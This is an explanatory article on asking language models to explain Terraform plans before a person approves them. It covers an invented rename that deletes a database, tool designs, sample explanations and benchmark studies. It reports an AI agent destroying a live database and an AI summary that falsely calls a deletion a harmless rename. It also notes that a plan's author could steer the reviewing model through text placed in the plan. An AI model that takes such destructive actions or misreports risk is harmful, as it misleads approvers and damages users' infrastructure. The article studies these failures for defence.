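# Asking a language model to explain Terraform plans before a person approves them

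## How a Terraform change is planned and approved

Terraform is a HashiCorp program that creates and changes cloud infrastructure (servers, networks, databases, permissions) according to text files. Before it changes anything, it prints a plan listing each resource it proposes to create, change or destroy, and teams commonly have a person approve the plan first. Long plans are tedious to read, so some reviewers, including security teams, now ask a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to explain in plain language what the plan will do and what is risky in it. Often, an AI system also wrote the change.

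Some people who run infrastructure would ask a language model to explain a Terraform plan before a person approves it. Others want the approver to read the plan without relying on a summary. Some would use policy as code, in which a program passes or rejects each plan by fixed rules, and others would let AI reviewers approve low-risk changes so that people can spend their time on the rest. Much of the disagreement is about what a plan contains and what a person has agreed to by approving one.

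### Configuration and state

Setting up a server by clicking through a cloud company's web pages works well enough for one server, but with several hundred, nobody remembers who clicked what or can rebuild the result. Infrastructure as code replaces the clicking with text files, called the configuration, that describe what should exist. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that Terraform's configuration language is declarative, meaning that the user describes the end state and Terraform works out the steps. Each server, network or database in the files is a resource, and users can group resources into reusable modules. Plugins called providers translate the configuration into requests to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure, Google Cloud and many other platforms.

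Terraform keeps a record, called the state, that links each configuration entry to one real object, because the configuration alone does not identify which database in an AWS account an entry describes. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of the entry `aws_instance.foo`, which corresponds to the server `i-abcd1234`. When Terraform creates an object, it writes the object's identity into the state next to the entry's address, which consists of the entry's name and the modules that contain it.

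Terraform uses addresses to match objects in its state to entries in the configuration. Newcomers are surprised that if an engineer changes an entry's address, Terraform plans to destroy the existing object because it no longer has a matching entry.

### The path of one change

The following case is invented. An online shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database on AWS and manages everything with Terraform. The team asks an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to clean up the naming in the configuration. The agent edits the files on a branch, a separate working copy, and opens a pull request: a proposal to merge the branch into the team's shared version, with a page where colleagues can comment and approve. The agent gives it the title "tidy module names". One of its edits looks like this:

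```
-module "db" {
+module "orders_db" {
   source = "./modules/database"
 }
```

In late 2026, it is not unusual for a coding agent to write a Terraform change. According to HashiCorp's *Changelog* (2026), coding agents have been able since November 6 to reach HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, through a beta connector that HashiCorp runs. An earlier version, from September 2025, already let agents trigger Terraform runs.

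Opening the pull request usually triggers a plan. HCP Terraform produces one for each pull request, as HashiCorp's *Collaborate with Terraform* describes. Other teams have their own automation post the output or ask the author to attach it. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how Terraform makes the plan. Terraform reads the real objects from the cloud provider and updates its state, compares the configuration with that state, and then proposes actions that should make the real objects match the configuration. Planning doesn't change any infrastructure.

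Colleagues now review the edited files alongside the plan. If they approve, somebody merges the pull request, and Terraform plans again from the merged files and the latest state. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* recommends that the team review this second plan too, because it can differ from the first. Someone may have merged another change or altered a server by hand since the first plan. Once a person confirms the second plan, Terraform applies it by sending the requests to AWS.

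### Reading the plan

For the invented pull request, Terraform's output would look roughly like this, with most of it cut:

```
Terraform will perform the following actions:

  # module.db.aws_db_instance.main will be destroyed
  # (because aws_db_instance.main is not in configuration)
  - resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      - db_name             = "orders" -> null
      - deletion_protection = false -> null
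      - password            = (sensitive value) -> null
      - skip_final_snapshot = true -> null
        ...
    }

  # module.network.aws_subnet.private[0] will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_subnet" "private" {
        id   = "subnet-0a41c7e2"
      ~ tags = {
          ~ "module" = "Network" -> "network"
        }
        ...
    }

  [39 more entries that change only this tag]

  # module.network.aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.db_clients
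  #   will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "db_clients" {
      ~ cidr_ipv4 = "10.0.0.0/16" -> "0.0.0.0/0"
        id        = "sgr-05d3e9b1"
        # (7 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # module.orders_db.aws_db_instance.main will be created
  + resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      + address  = (known after apply)
      + db_name  = "orders"
      + password = (sensitive value)
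        ...
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 41 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol at the start of each entry gives the action. HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior* defines four of them:

| Symbol | Wording in the plan | When Terraform proposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `+` | will be created | The configuration has an entry, and the state ties no real object to it |
| `~` | will be updated in-place | A setting has changed, and the provider can change it on the existing object |
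| `-` | will be destroyed | The state has an object, and the configuration no longer has its entry |
| `-/+` or `+/-` | must be replaced | A setting has changed that the provider cannot change on an existing object |

Replacement, in the last row, needs the most attention. Terraform either destroys the resource and then creates a new one with the new settings (`-/+`), or creates the new one before destroying the old one (`+/-`). Whether this matters depends on the resource. A web server that holds no data of its own may be running again in a minute, but a new database will be empty unless someone restores its contents.

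When a changed setting forces Terraform to replace a resource, the plan marks that setting with the comment "forces replacement". HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* gives a harmless example where the resource is a randomly generated pet name such as "more-swan". The reader changes a secret key that the name depends on, and the plan shows the resource as "must be replaced", with "forces replacement" beside the group of settings that contains the key.

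The same tutorial shows two placeholders that a plan displays instead of a value. "(known after apply)" stands for a value that does not exist yet, usually because the cloud provider assigns it on creation, like the network address of the new orders database. "(sensitive value)" stands for a value that Terraform has but keeps off the screen because an author or a provider marked it as secret. A reviewer can see that a password is changing but not what it is changing to. A plan also omits some kinds of drift (differences between the real infrastructure and Terraform's files or records).

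Terraform also hides most unchanged settings. In the firewall entry above, the address range changes from `10.0.0.0/16`, the 65,536 private addresses that begin with 10.0, to `0.0.0.0/0`, which is every IPv4 address on the internet. The port number did not change, so it is one of the seven hidden attributes. The only hint in the entry that this rule guards the database is the name `db_clients`, and whoever wrote the rule could have given it a poor name.

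Then comes the closing count, and it is coarser than it looks. The printing code that HashiCorp shipped in an older release, 1.4.7, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a plan has *C* creations, *U* in-place updates, *D* deletions and *R* replacements. The last line then reads:

> *C* + *R* to add, *U* to change, *D* + *R* to destroy

"1 to add, 1 to destroy" can therefore mean either one replacement, or one new resource and one unrelated deletion. The 41 changes also get equal weight, even though 40 of them correct the capital letter in a tag (a label used for searching and billing) and the other opens a firewall rule to the whole internet.

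### The missing "moved" block

The one addition and the one deletion are the same production database. The agent renamed the module from `db` to `orders_db`, which changed the database's address from `module.db.aws_db_instance.main` to `module.orders_db.aws_db_instance.main`. Terraform's state lists the database under the old address and the configuration lists it under the new one, and by default Terraform treats the two entries as separate resources.

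The remedy is four lines. As HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains, an author can add a "moved" block that gives the old and the new address:

```
moved {
  from = module.db
  to   = module.orders_db
}
```

Terraform then checks its state for objects under the old address before planning, and treats them as though it had created them under the new one. With this block, the invented plan would have ended in "0 to add, 41 to change, 0 to destroy". The plan would still have listed the database with the words "has moved to", but Terraform doesn't count such moves in the totals.

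Terraform defaults to destroying and recreating objects because much infrastructure is disposable. HashiCorp's *Move Resources* calls this outcome "usually" fine, with an exception for objects that the team needs to preserve. A production database is a clear example of the exception, but Terraform has no general way to distinguish it from a test server, though some settings help. In the extract, `deletion_protection = false` means that AWS will not refuse the deletion, and `skip_final_snapshot = true` means that it will not take a final backup first. A reader who knows what those two lines do will stop there, but they look routine to anyone else.

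The rename is also harder to spot than a replacement. HashiCorp's *Use configuration to move resources* has readers move a server and a firewall group into new modules without "moved" blocks, and shows the resulting plan, "4 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy". Terraform lists all eight as separate creations and deletions, not as replacements. The plan therefore doesn't contain "forces replacement" or "must be replaced", and a reviewer who sensibly searches for those phrases finds nothing.

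The deletion and the creation are not listed together either. The entries in that tutorial are in order of address, and the old firewall group and its two rules all come before any of their new counterparts. In the invented plan, the whole `network` module falls between `db` and `orders_db`, so 41 entries separate the deletion from the creation. The reason given for the deletion also gives little help. The note in brackets omits the module's name, and a reviewer who searches the files for `aws_db_instance.main` will find that resource still in the module's source folder.

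Unlike in an ordinary replacement, nothing links the old database to the new one, which also affects the harm. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* notes that Terraform works in parallel on resources that do not depend on each other. Terraform can therefore delete the old database before the new one is up.

### The plan as data

The printed plan is for people. For programs, Terraform can convert a saved plan into JSON, a standard text format for structured data. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents the result, usually called plan JSON. Its central part is a list named `resource_changes`, with one item for each resource. Shortened, the item for the old database would be:

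```
{
  "address": "module.db.aws_db_instance.main",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "before": { "db_name": "orders", ... },
    "after": null
  },
  "action_reason": "delete_because_no_resource_config"
}
```

`before` and `after` hold the resource's values before and after the change, including the ones that stay the same. The firewall rule's port, which is missing from the printed plan, is among them. Values that can't be determined until the change is applied are marked in `after_unknown`. Two more fields mark which values are sensitive, but the secrets themselves are still readable in the file, so pasting plan JSON into a chatbot can expose them.

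A replacement carries two actions, `["delete", "create"]` or the reverse, and its `replace_paths` field identifies the setting that caused it. HashiCorp chose this form so that a program can scan for the word "delete" and catch every change that destroys an object. That scan would flag the orders database, which a search for "must be replaced" misses, but it would also flag every intended deletion. If the author has used a "moved" block, the item also has a `previous_address`.

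A model that explains a plan may get the printed text, the plan JSON, the edited files or some combination, and these contain different information. A model with only the printed text has no more access to the port number than the human reviewer does.

### Which plan the approver approves

A plan that isn't saved to a file is a speculative plan. It describes what Terraform would do, but nobody can apply it. The plan on a pull request is normally speculative. Adding the `-out` option creates a saved plan, a file that Terraform can apply later. Terraform then makes only the changes listed in the file, even if it runs on another machine, and HashiCorp presents this as the guarantee that the changes made are the ones the team approved.

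The guarantee covers only the saved plan file, not any earlier plan. If a reviewer approves a pull request on Monday based on its speculative plan and the team merges it on Wednesday, Terraform makes a new plan on Wednesday. HashiCorp tells users to check that final plan again before applying it. A model's explanation from Monday describes Monday's plan, so somebody has to ask for a new explanation if the plan has changed.

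Saving a plan also changes when approval happens. Running `terraform apply` without a saved plan creates a new plan and shows a prompt that accepts only the word "yes". Terraform applies a saved plan immediately, without a prompt, so any approval has to come earlier, through the team's own procedure. In HCP Terraform, this is usually a run that waits for someone to press a button.

### What the approver has to judge

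An engineer working alone approves their own plan. In a team, the approver is typically a colleague who reviews the pull request. Larger companies often have a platform team that runs shared infrastructure, and may require its approval, or a security team's approval when a change touches permissions or network access. Advertising from Terrateam, which sells approval software for Terraform, shows a change that needed two approvals from the platform team and one from security. Some teams let a program approve routine plans automatically, and Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* suggests using its rule engine for this.

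The person approving the change has to work out what it will do. The plan provides most of the answer to a reader who gets through all 43 entries and knows that a deletion at the top and a creation at the bottom refer to the same database.

The approver also has to judge whether somebody intended the change. The plan doesn't show this, so the approver compares it with the title, the description and the edited files, or asks the author. HashiCorp gives checking intent as the reason to review the files and plan side by side. Here the title describes tidying up names, which fits forty of the entries but not the deleted database or the open firewall rule. A human author could probably resolve this by answering a quick question. An AI agent will answer too, but it is less clear how useful its answer is if it never noticed that a rename deletes resources.

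The hardest of these judgments is what the change could harm, because most of the relevant information is outside Terraform. The blast radius of a deleted database, meaning how much would be harmed if the change went wrong, depends on which services read from it, how many customers are ordering at that hour and whether anyone has tested the backups. HashiCorp's guide lists similar questions for the final review: whether to expect disruption, which parts are high risk, what to watch during the apply and whom to warn. A team may approve of a change but postpone it to a maintenance window. For some changes, however, a teammate needs only the status line on the pull request, according to the guide. That line shows whether the plan contains any changes.

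Dale (2026) similarly says in *Reviewing Infrastructure as Code Changes* that AI can write and modify infrastructure code quickly, but the reviewer still has to understand what is happening well enough to judge what might go wrong. Dale's main advice is to try the change on a pre-production copy first. This would work for the orders database if the copy held some data and someone checked afterwards whether the data was still there.

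## The case for asking a model to explain the plan

Security engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, must approve some of its infrastructure changes. According to *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of staff interviews from July 2025, they review these changes by copying the Terraform plan into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and asking "what's this going to do? Am I going to regret this?" Anthropic reports that reviews happen "much faster" this way and that developers no longer get stuck waiting for them.

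The company gives no measurement of this. In its account of the security team, it reports a cut from 10–15 minutes to about 5, but that is for the time engineers need to understand a problem while debugging an incident, when they give Claude Code error traces and documentation. Anthropic (2025) repeats the debugging claim in a companion blog post, which doesn't mention Terraform plans. Anthropic sells Claude Code. The account is decent evidence that a security team works this way, but weak evidence of how much the team gains.

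### Why approvers want help

People miss problems that are plainly visible in a Terraform plan. Truth in IT's *AI-Powered Terraform Plan Analysis with Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a summary of a HashiCorp webinar, quotes a presenter whose security team had found a misconfigured firewall group: "It was right there in the Terraform plan. I just didn't catch it." Khan, in *I built a CLI that catches dangerous Terraform changes*, recalls checking plans of about 300 lines by hand until missing a rule that opened port 22, used for remote logins, to the whole internet. Khan complains that a replaced production database and a changed tag look the same in the output. The problem is worse in longer plans, and Kumar, in *HashiCorp built an MCP server for writing Terraform*, says real production plans run to thousands of lines, with the risky entries scattered among a hundred routine ones.

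Approvers also get tired. Blanco (2026), in *Cómo armar un revisor de Terraform con IA en CI*, describes a pull request with a dozen affected resources that arrives at five on a Friday, when the reviewer is already thinking about the weekend. Blanco argues that if the team doubles, so does the number of infrastructure changes, but each reviewer has no more attention than before. Kuryzhev, in *AI Code Review for Terraform PRs*, worries about the reviewer on the twelfth pull request of the day. A pipeline can run the same prompt on every plan, regardless of how many came before it.

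Many approvers were never experts. VK observes in *Using AI to Explain Terraform Plans to Humans* that experienced engineers learn to scan for a few danger signs, such as replacements and wider permissions, but that this takes time. For someone who has never run a database on AWS, a model can explain in one sentence what a line like `skip_final_snapshot = true` in the orders plan means.

Then there is the queue. HashiCorp's *Terraform Cloud Run Tasks are Now Generally Available* notes that handing code to other teams for review slows developers down. A small saving in reading time can shorten the wait by much more than itself. Suppose that five plans an hour reach one security engineer at random times, and that each takes ten minutes on average to review. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to decision is

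> 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours,

where *λ* is the number of plans that arrive per hour and *μ* is the number that the engineer could review per hour. With these figures it is 1 / (6 − 5), a full hour. If explanations cut the average review to seven and a half minutes, *μ* rises to 8 and the total falls to 1 / (8 − 5), or twenty minutes. Two and a half minutes less reading saves each developer forty minutes. The catch is that careless skimming shortens the queue just as well, so a shorter queue doesn't show that anyone is reviewing better.

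AI agents lengthen the queue of plans waiting for approval. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing changes to verifying and approving them, because agents write in seconds what used to take days. The company would let an agent explain its change but not approve it.

### From plan to comment

The engineers at Anthropic paste plans in by hand. A team that wants an explanation on every pull request can automate this, starting with commands like these:

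```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan > plan.json
jq '[.resource_changes[]
     | select(.change.actions != ["no-op"])]' plan.json > changes.json
```

The first two lines save a plan and convert it to plan JSON. The third removes every resource that Terraform will leave unchanged. Terraform Weekly's *Issue #286* (2026) describes a review tool by Shrihari Haridas that does similar trimming before sending the plan to Claude, at a cost of about two cents a run. Trimming saves money and gives the model less irrelevant material to confuse it, but it can also remove details the model needs. For example, a script that also removes unchanged attributes would keep the firewall rule's new address range but drop its port number.

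Secrets also have to be removed. A script can blank out the values that plan JSON marks as sensitive, but catching a password that nobody declared sensitive takes a filter that recognizes passwords. Terraform Plan Analyzer, an open-source add-on for HCP Terraform, has such a filter. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using language models. *Terraform Plan Analyzer を利用して Terraform Plan の内容を要約してみた* (たかくに, 2025) shows the filter's settings, which mask email addresses and usernames and block passwords and AWS keys. If the filter blocks an input, the approver gets a fixed message that no response is available instead of an explanation. The same settings leave Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks switched off, so it would not stop text that a plan's author wrote to steer the model, for instance in a resource's description.

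Next, the tool adds context that the plan lacks. In the design Blanco describes, from a November 2026 blueprint, this context is a plain-language policy file that the team keeps beside its Terraform files. The Plan Analyzer can look things up. For example, if a plan changes a server's machine image, the model can fetch the release notes and compare the versions. Cost estimates also need outside data, because a plan contains no prices.

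The prompt can be short. The one Blanco quotes tells the model to check the plan JSON against each rule in the policy and, for every violation, to return the rule, its severity, the resource address, what changed and a one-paragraph recommendation. It ends with "Do not approve, merge, or apply anything."

Finally, the tool posts the answer where the approver will see it, usually as a comment on the pull request or on the run's page in HCP Terraform. Oracle's *AI Terraform Plan Analyzer* instead puts it in the console output of Jenkins, a program that runs build pipelines, so the approver has to find it in the log.

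Where the model runs also determines which plan it explains. Blanco's reviewer runs when someone opens or updates a pull request, so it describes the speculative plan. HCP Terraform can call the Plan Analyzer during the run, after making the plan it is about to apply. If another engineer's merge adds a deletion between the two plans, only the Plan Analyzer can report it.

### Comparing the designs

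The Plan Analyzer's README, aws-ia's *Runtask Terraform Plan Analyzer*, presents it as a source of insight that leaves existing processes undisturbed. env zero's *Ai Powered Summaries & Error Insights* documents a button in a commercial Terraform service, and Martius and Nazareth, in *Introducing AI Mate*, describe a feature that their company, Terramate, built for developers who aren't Terraform experts. Together with Blanco's reviewer, they differ as follows:

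| Design | What goes to the model | What comes back | Can it stop a change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan Analyzer, from aws-ia | Plan output that has passed the filter for keys and passwords | A summary, security and operational concerns, and a comparison of machine images | Yes, if the team makes the check mandatory and the check returns a failure |
| Summaries from env zero | The plan file, environment variables without their sensitive values, and logs | An overview, the changes that deserve a closer look, and recommendations | The documentation describes no way to block |
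| AI Mate, from Martius and Nazareth | Data from plan files and pipeline logs, without sensitive values | An explanation in plain language that covers all affected parts of the infrastructure | The announcement describes no way to block |
| The reviewer in Blanco | Plan JSON and the team's policy file | Findings with a severity, an address and a recommendation | Yes: a HIGH finding blocks the pull request, and a MEDIUM one only warns |

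The "yes" for the Plan Analyzer needs qualifying. It is a run task, an outside check that HCP Terraform calls at a set point in a run, here usually between the plan and the apply. According to Truth in IT, the outside service has ten minutes to return a pass or a fail. A team can make the task advisory, so that a failure only produces a warning, or mandatory, so that a failure halts the run. But neither Truth in IT nor the README describes a rule that turns a dangerous finding into a failure. A team that expects the Plan Analyzer to stop a database deletion should try it on a test database first.

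Blanco's reviewer can block a merge, but a person decides whether to merge. The reviewer has no cloud credentials or command-line access, so it can't change any infrastructure, and if the model is wrong, the result is a bad comment, a needless block or a missed danger. Another part of the pipeline has to produce the plan, and Blanco suggests using a role with read-only access to do it.

With env zero's button, nothing goes to the model until somebody clicks "Summarize", which limits how much data leaves the team's control. It also means that an approver who is wrongly sure a change is harmless will never see the summary.

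Martius and Nazareth don't guarantee that AI Mate is always right, and they find that it does better on smaller stacks (parts of the infrastructure that a team deploys separately). This is a problem for the argument from long plans, because the tool is least reliable on the plans that people most want explained. They advise splitting the infrastructure into smaller pieces, which would also help a human reader.

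Harness' *IaCM Blast Radius Agent*, the documentation of a commercial pipeline tool, describes a more ambitious use of the model's answer. A model reads the plan together with a map of which resources depend on which, gives the plan a risk score from 1 to 10 and explains the main reasons. The team can then have the pipeline ask for a person's approval only when the score is high enough. With that setting, the model's score determines whether anyone reviews the plan, rather than the model only explaining it to someone who would review it anyway.

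Approvers can also ask questions instead of reading the fixed report. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* announces a program that connects AI assistants to HCP Terraform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside tools and data. An assistant can then read a plan and explain it in conversation. For the orders plan, an approver might ask whether the database at the top is related to the one at the bottom. InfoQ's *Terraform MCP Server Enables AI Assistants to Interact with Terraform Infrastructure* (2026) reports HashiCorp's warning not to use the server with untrusted assistants or models, because it can expose Terraform data. Kumar has the same concern about services that ask people to upload their plans, since a plan shows an attacker who has which permissions and which firewall rules exist. Kumar's own tool reads the plan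 on the reviewer's computer instead.

### Two explanations of the orders plan

Here is an explanation of the online shop's invented plan that an approver could use:

> Two changes need a decision before anyone applies this plan. First, Terraform will delete the orders database, `module.db.aws_db_instance.main`, and create a new one, `module.orders_db.aws_db_instance.main`. Both have the database name "orders", so this is probably a side effect of renaming the module. Deletion protection is off (`deletion_protection = false`), and AWS will not take a final backup (`skip_final_snapshot = true`). If the author only wanted a new name, a "moved" block from `module.db` to `module.orders_db` should keep the existing database. Second, the firewall rule `module.network.aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.db_clients` will admit traffic from any IPv4 address (`0.0.0.0/0`) instead of only `10.0.0.0/16`.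 Its name suggests that it protects the database. The title "tidy module names" does not cover this change. The other 40 updates only correct a capital letter in a tag. The plan does not show whether a recent backup exists or which services use the database.

And here is one that reads just as smoothly:

> This pull request standardizes module names across the infrastructure. Most of the changes are tag updates to networking resources, which do not affect running services. It also renames the database module to the clearer `orders_db` and updates a related security group rule to match. The plan adds 1 resource, changes 41 and destroys 1, as is common in a refactor. The overall risk is low.

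Most of the second explanation is true. Forty of the 43 entries are tag updates, and the totals are right. But "moves" is wrong, because Terraform will delete the database, and "to match" gives a reason for the firewall change that isn't in the plan. Both errors follow from the title of the pull request. A model that gets the author's description as context can repeat it, and here the author was an AI agent that hadn't detected the problem.

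The first explanation is also much easier to check. An approver can search the plan for its three addresses and confirm both dangers in a minute or so. The second gives no addresses, and its most important claim, that the risk is low, is true only if nothing in the plan is dangerous, so the approver has to read all 43 entries to check it. The sample explanation that VK proposes has the same problem. It includes the line "No IAM policies were expanded" (IAM is the AWS system for permissions), which is useful to know, but nobody can confirm it without going through every permission in the plan. The usefulness of even the first explanation depends on whether approvers check it.

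One published summary has some of the weaknesses of the second explanation. In February 2025, たかくに, a consultant at the Japanese company Classmethod, ran the Plan Analyzer on a plan to create 54 resources for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run applications, and liked how concise the result was. The summary correctly stated that Terraform would delete nothing, which anyone can confirm from the closing count. But it described a new private network and infrastructure built "from scratch", while Terraform's output shows that the network and three of its subnets already existed. It also left out that the cluster's control interface would accept connections from `0.0.0.0/0`. Callers would still have to log in, and many teams accept this setting, but a security reviewer would want to know about it.

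This was a single run, probably with an old model. The README gives Claude 3 Sonnet, from February 2024, as the default, while Truth in IT's summary of the webinar already refers to Claude Sonnet 4. Models have improved greatly since Claude 3 Sonnet, so the errors are weak evidence of how often a current model would make them, but they do show what to ask of an explanation. In the webinar's demonstration, the Plan Analyzer found open database ports and publicly accessible storage in a configuration that the presenters had made insecure on purpose. A more demanding test would put one such fault in a plan that otherwise looks routine.

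Kumar's tool tries to make the good kind of explanation more likely by leaving less to the model. Ordinary code checks the plan JSON for deletions or replacements of resources that hold data, newly public firewall rules, and changes to sensitive types of resource. It returns a list of findings with their resource addresses, and Claude writes them up and answers follow-up questions. Because fixed code selects the changes, a large number of tag updates can't lead the model to leave out the database change.

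But the model also receives only what the code looks for. The version that Kumar describes would flag the database in the orders plan, because it treats `aws_db_instance` as a type that holds data. Its check for public exposure covers only Google Cloud's firewall rules so far, though AWS support is planned. The open firewall rule would therefore get, at most, a general warning that a sensitive resource is changing. A model that reads the whole plan might notice that the rule is open. Using both methods would take little extra effort, provided that the approver can tell which findings came from the code and which from the model.

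### Measured effects

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether explanations shorten the review of Terraform plans or reduce the number of dangerous changes that people approve. In its announcement of the MCP server, HashiCorp claims both faster reviews and fewer misreadings, and on its page Oracle claims more confidence in deployments, but neither gives figures for these claims. The available numbers describe the tools themselves. For example, the Plan Analyzer takes 15–30 seconds to produce an explanation, according to Truth in IT. The approver then needs more time to read and check it.

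The nearest measurement comes from a different kind of review. In *AI in the Pipeline*, Rao (2025) describes adding a model to the build-and-test pipeline at a company with dozens of pull requests a week. The model commented on risky changes, suggested tests and annotated release logs. A run took 18–22 minutes when the pipeline had to wait for the model, instead of about 8. Rao then had the model comment after the build finished, so that nobody waited.

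Long prompts and repeated attempts caused part of the delay, and a short prompt on a trimmed plan should be much quicker. Incorrect comments, another of Rao's problems, would be harder to avoid. One comment said a piece of code was unused when the program plainly used it, and reviewers felt obliged to deal with every comment. Rao's remedy was to check the comments with conventional tools where possible and to label the unconfirmed ones "[Advisory]". For a Terraform plan, the equivalent check is to look up the address that the explanation cites.

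## The case for reading the plan without relying on a summary

An approver can check a claim in an explanation by looking up the address it cites, but that won't reveal what the explanation left out. People who want approvers to read the plan themselves base their argument on this limitation. The plan is Terraform's own list of what it will do, and a summary is a model's selection from that list. A summary of a database replacement could be entirely correct and still omit `skip_final_snapshot = true`, the setting that stops AWS from taking a last backup.

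Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, a guide current as of July 2026, argues most fully for reading the plan itself. It calls the plan "the ground truth" and warns that summaries can omit the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous. Scalr sells a platform that runs Terraform, checks plans and controls who may approve them, so it benefits when teams want more of these controls. However, reviewers can follow the guide's advice on reading plans with only the pull request and the plan.

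Scalr argues that an approver who reads only the results of automated checks or an AI agent's analysis is trusting somebody else's choice of what counts as dangerous. It would still run syntax checks, security scanners and policy rules before a person looks at a change, and it accepts that the author may use an AI agent to work through a large plan.

### A fixed reading order

Terraform prints a plan roughly in order of address, which has nothing to do with danger. Scalr has reviewers follow an order of their own:

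1. Context, before any code. The reviewer confirms which workspace (a set of infrastructure with its own state), cloud account and region the change targets. Then the reviewer checks whether the change touches the source of a module or the lockfile, which records provider versions, and whether the author wrote for the version that the team uses.
2. Deletions and replacements. The reviewer reads every one and asks for a reason. If the author's description doesn't mention a replacement, the review stops there.
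3. Actions and provisioners. An action makes Terraform trigger an operation in another system without changing a resource. A provisioner runs a script when Terraform creates or destroys a resource.
4. Outputs and sensitive values. Outputs are values that one configuration publishes for others to use, so a change here can break something that the pull request never touched.
5. Drift. If the plan reports a manual change to the real infrastructure, the reviewer works out whether applying the plan would undo it or make it permanent by accident.

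Approvers need context before they read a plan, because reading the wrong plan correctly doesn't help them. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation could not correctly distinguish what was real from what it could safely delete. Instead of cleaning up duplicates, it destroyed the live site's network, services and database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and concluded that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks. Even a careful reader will approve a list of deletions if they believe it contains only duplicates.

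Some automated explanations miss what a reader checks in the third and fourth steps. The commands shown earlier for sending a plan to a model keep only the `resource_changes` list. Plan JSON records actions and outputs outside that list, so a model that gets the trimmed file cannot report them.

In the online shop's orders plan, the second step finds the database at once. It doesn't even need a model, because the scan for "delete" described earlier takes one command:

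```
jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))
  | .address' plan.json
```

This prints a single line, `module.db.aws_db_instance.main`. The pull request gives no reason for the deletion, so the reviewer goes back to the author.

Terraform updates the open firewall rule in place, and none of Scalr's steps for reading the plan covers updates in place. The guide instead relies on a policy rule against `0.0.0.0/0`, which it would run before a person looks, and a check of address ranges when reading the code. A reviewer who adopted only the reading order would catch the database change but could easily approve the firewall change.

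### Tidy code that is wrong

Clumsy code from a human author used to be a useful warning. Scalr notes that an AI agent writes equally idiomatic Terraform whether it is right or wrong, so the reviewer can't judge correctness from style. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to repair a misconfiguration, returned valid Terraform that changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false. That was the wrong setting, although removing a server's public address looks like a sensible security fix.

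Scalr lists other faults that look harmless in the edited files. One is a rename without a "moved" block, the mistake in the orders plan. Another is granting every permission, which is the quickest way for an agent to get rid of a permission error. An agent that can't find a value may also guess one, and a guessed address range looks exactly like one that somebody chose.

Reviewers often don't know they are reading an agent's work. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests that people and programs opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. In 10,779 of them, an agent opened the pull request or was disclosed in its description. In another 27,842, only the individual commits had traces of an agent, such as a co-author line. A team that wants to review AI-written changes more strictly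 would have to search the commits to find most of them, a step it can skip if it reads every plan the same way.

### Errors that survive into a valid plan

Several studies have measured how often models get infrastructure code wrong. Only the errors that Terraform doesn't catch reach an approver, because Terraform produces no plan when it catches one.

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write Terraform for 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure. Terraform's own checks rejected 288 of the results. Another 46 passed those checks but broke rules that encoded the description's requirements, and the remaining 124 passed both.

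Nearly 95% of the errors in the rejected configurations concerned the provider's schema, which lists the valid resource types and settings. The most common error was using a setting that the resource doesn't have. Nekrasov and colleagues compared 326 of these settings with the AWS provider's change history and concluded that the model had invented 309 and that the other 17 were out of date. Such errors waste the author's time but are no danger to the approver.

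The 46 configurations that passed are more worrying. The model used the wrong type of resource in 14 cases, left out a necessary one in 12, used an outdated one in 10, and misconfigured the right one in 6. For example, a request for a serverless cluster in MSK, Amazon's message-streaming service, produced an ordinary cluster. That mistake appears in the plan, but a resource the model left out has no entry there, so the reader has to compare the plan with the request to find the omission.

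Some of these failures may be unfair to the model. The MSK request also asked for three broker nodes, which users can't specify for a serverless cluster. In another task, the model failed because it left out `tier = "WebServer"`, even though that value is the AWS provider's default.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, ran 186 tasks from an updated version of the same benchmark and recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. With one attempt per task and no access to documentation, the results compare as follows:

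| Study and model | Failed before a valid plan | Valid plan, but broke the task's rules | Succeeded | Share of valid plans that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nekrasov and colleagues, GPT-4o | 288 of 458 | 46 | 124 | 27% |
| Jouini, GPT-4o | 91 of 186 | 18 | 77 | 19% |
| Jouini, GPT-5.4 | 42 of 186 | 28 | 116 | 19% |

GPT-5.4 is a much better model than GPT-4o and failed before the plan less than half as often. But an approver sees only valid plans, and about one in five of each model's valid plans broke the rules. When a model stops making the errors that Terraform catches, more of its remaining errors reach the later check, which Jouini calls "failure promotion."

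Retries have the same effect. Jouini gave GPT-4o access to documentation and let it correct its work up to three times using the error messages. Failures before GPT-4o produced a valid plan fell from 46 to 15, while valid plans that broke the rules rose from 9 to 14. Coding agents commonly work this way, running Terraform's checks and fixing what fails before they open a pull request.

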